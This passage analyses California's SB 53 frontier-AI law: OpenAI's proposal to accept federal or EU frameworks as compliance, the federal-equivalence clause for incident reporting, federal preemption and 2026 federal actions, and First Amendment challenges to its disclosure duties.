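OpenAI had asked California for a simpler arrangement a month before the Legislature passed SB 53. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Code, or reached a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced plans to sign the Code, and it had committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on testing its models.

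Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicated and inconsistent rules, and that national bodies can run tests a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and expertise in national security. He added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws, so inconsistent rules would burden only their American competitors.

The point about expertise is a good one, since a company's report wouldn't give Cal OES's small staff access to classified information about biological weapons. But SB 53 requires companies to publish information about their models, and a company could let CAISI test its model and publish nothing. Under the European Code, most of the important documents go to regulators. As worded, the proposal would also have let a company satisfy California by signing a framework or entering an agreement, whether or not it then complied.

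SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of California's if Cal OES has designated the federal law, regulation or guidance document that contains it. Under section 22757.13, which AGORA reproduces, Cal OES may designate a document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard.

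The clause covers only incident reporting, because it deems the developer compliant with "this section", and the other main duties are in section 22757.12. Alder would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports, follow the framework, and send Cal OES its internal-use summaries. European rules can't qualify under the clause.

The clause could make a voluntary federal standard binding. The federal document can be guidance, but once Alder declares that it will follow designated guidance, failing to meet it violates SB 53. Cal OES doesn't appear to have designated anything so far.

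New York's clause is also limited to incident reports, and a company that uses it must send the state copies of whatever it reports to federal authorities. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime required equivalent independent audits, and no such federal law exists.

A bill much closer to OpenAI's request appeared in Illinois in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have met the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by European safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, later co-sponsored SB 315, which has neither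 the liability shield nor a European option.

OpenAI had changed its position by then. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company endorsed the three states' shared template as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The technology industry lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but according to NYU Stern, OpenAI and Anthropic did not take part.

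### Can the federal government override SB 53?

Federal preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can do this expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find preemption where a company can't obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the federal one, or where Congress intended federal law alone to govern the subject.

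Federal and state laws can cover the same subject without conflicting. If Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, Alder could file both that report and the one California requires. But if Congress prohibited states from requiring AI developers to publish risk assessments, California could no longer enforce SB 53's requirement to publish them.

SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The US Constitution would produce the same result without this clause, but the clause makes clear that only the preempted part stops applying. A separate clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court invalidates one provision.

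Under a neighbouring clause, which may matter sooner, SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose Alder signs a contract with a federal laboratory to test whether its model could provide help with nuclear weapons, and the contract forbids publication of the results. Alder could leave those results out of its transparency report but would still have to publish the rest.

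#### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states whose laws stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

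Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be "prime targets". But an executive order instructs federal officials and doesn't repeal state statutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preempting the state AI laws generally requires an act of Congress. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. The Justice Department could also argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but the law would stay in force unless a court agreed. No court appears to have ruled against SB 53 on that ground.

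#### Congress

The White House followed the order with the National Policy Framework for AI, which called for preempting state laws that regulate "AI development". That could easily include SB 53.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework that same week (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

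None of these proposals became law. By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in AI had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete. In late November, a bipartisan group of governors recommended clarifying state and federal roles, which were still unsettled (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026).

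#### Voluntary federal commitments

The administration meanwhile moved towards testing frontier models itself. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. A second executive order, on 1 June, asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

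The resulting framework for reviewing models was voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others discussed it at the White House on 4 August. The administration still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An unpublished framework can do some of what Lehane wanted from federal testing, but it can't replace a law whose main purpose is to inform the public.

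At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on those controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

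The Joint Commitment's audit provisions go further than SB 53's. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. The most important question for SB 53 is what happens when a company does not keep its promises.

The Joint Commitment does not preempt state law, because it is not federal law. Cal OES probably couldn't designate it under the equivalence clause either, since its reported terms cover controls and assessments but not incident reports. It could still have legal effects in California if a company copied its promises into an SB 53 framework or made false claims about keeping those promises.

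### Does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Developers could object that SB 53 makes them write and publish their views on catastrophic risk, a subject on which informed people disagree.

xAI has already raised a free-speech objection to another California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and also takes its trade secrets. A federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal was pending in July 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

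Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief defending AB 2013. The brief argues that governments have long been free to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. This argument refers to a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, the government usually needs to show only that a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts may apply strict scrutiny to other required disclosures, and few laws survive it.

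AB 2013 fits the lenient test fairly well, because a data set's source is a fact. SB 53 is more mixed:

| Duty under SB 53 | How far the defence of AB 2013 carries over |
|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date, languages and restrictions | Almost completely: these are plain facts about a product |
| Summarise test results and the role of outside evaluators | Largely: the results are facts, though the company has to choose and explain them |
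| Publish a framework and justify changes to it | Partly: the company describes its own conduct, but must also give reasons |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk | Least: an assessment can be an opinion on a disputed subject |
| Report incidents and internal-use assessments to Cal OES | Partly: the reports are confidential, but the assessments can still contain opinions |

A challenger would probably rely on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. It reasoned that the state was compelling companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

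Like the first law, SB 53 requires risk assessments, and a court could find that troubling. But both earlier laws pressed companies to judge other people's lawful speech, which raised the suspicion that the state wanted them to remove it. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a company's own product. A company may reach its own conclusions about those risks and report that it considers them small. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also unusually strong. Most of SB 53 will therefore probably survive in court, but the duty to summarise risk assessments is more open to challenge than anything in AB 2013.

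xAI's trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from their published documents. The ban on false statements is also easy to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. A company would have a better argument if the state tried to punish an opinion about a disputed scientific question, though the act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that danger.

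The Ninth Circuit's decision could matter more for SB 53 if xAI wins. A ruling for California might establish only that a state can require developers to disclose facts about training data, leaving open whether it can require risk assessments. If the court held that a state can't require even those facts, California would have difficulty defending SB 53, which also requires developers to disclose their judgments.
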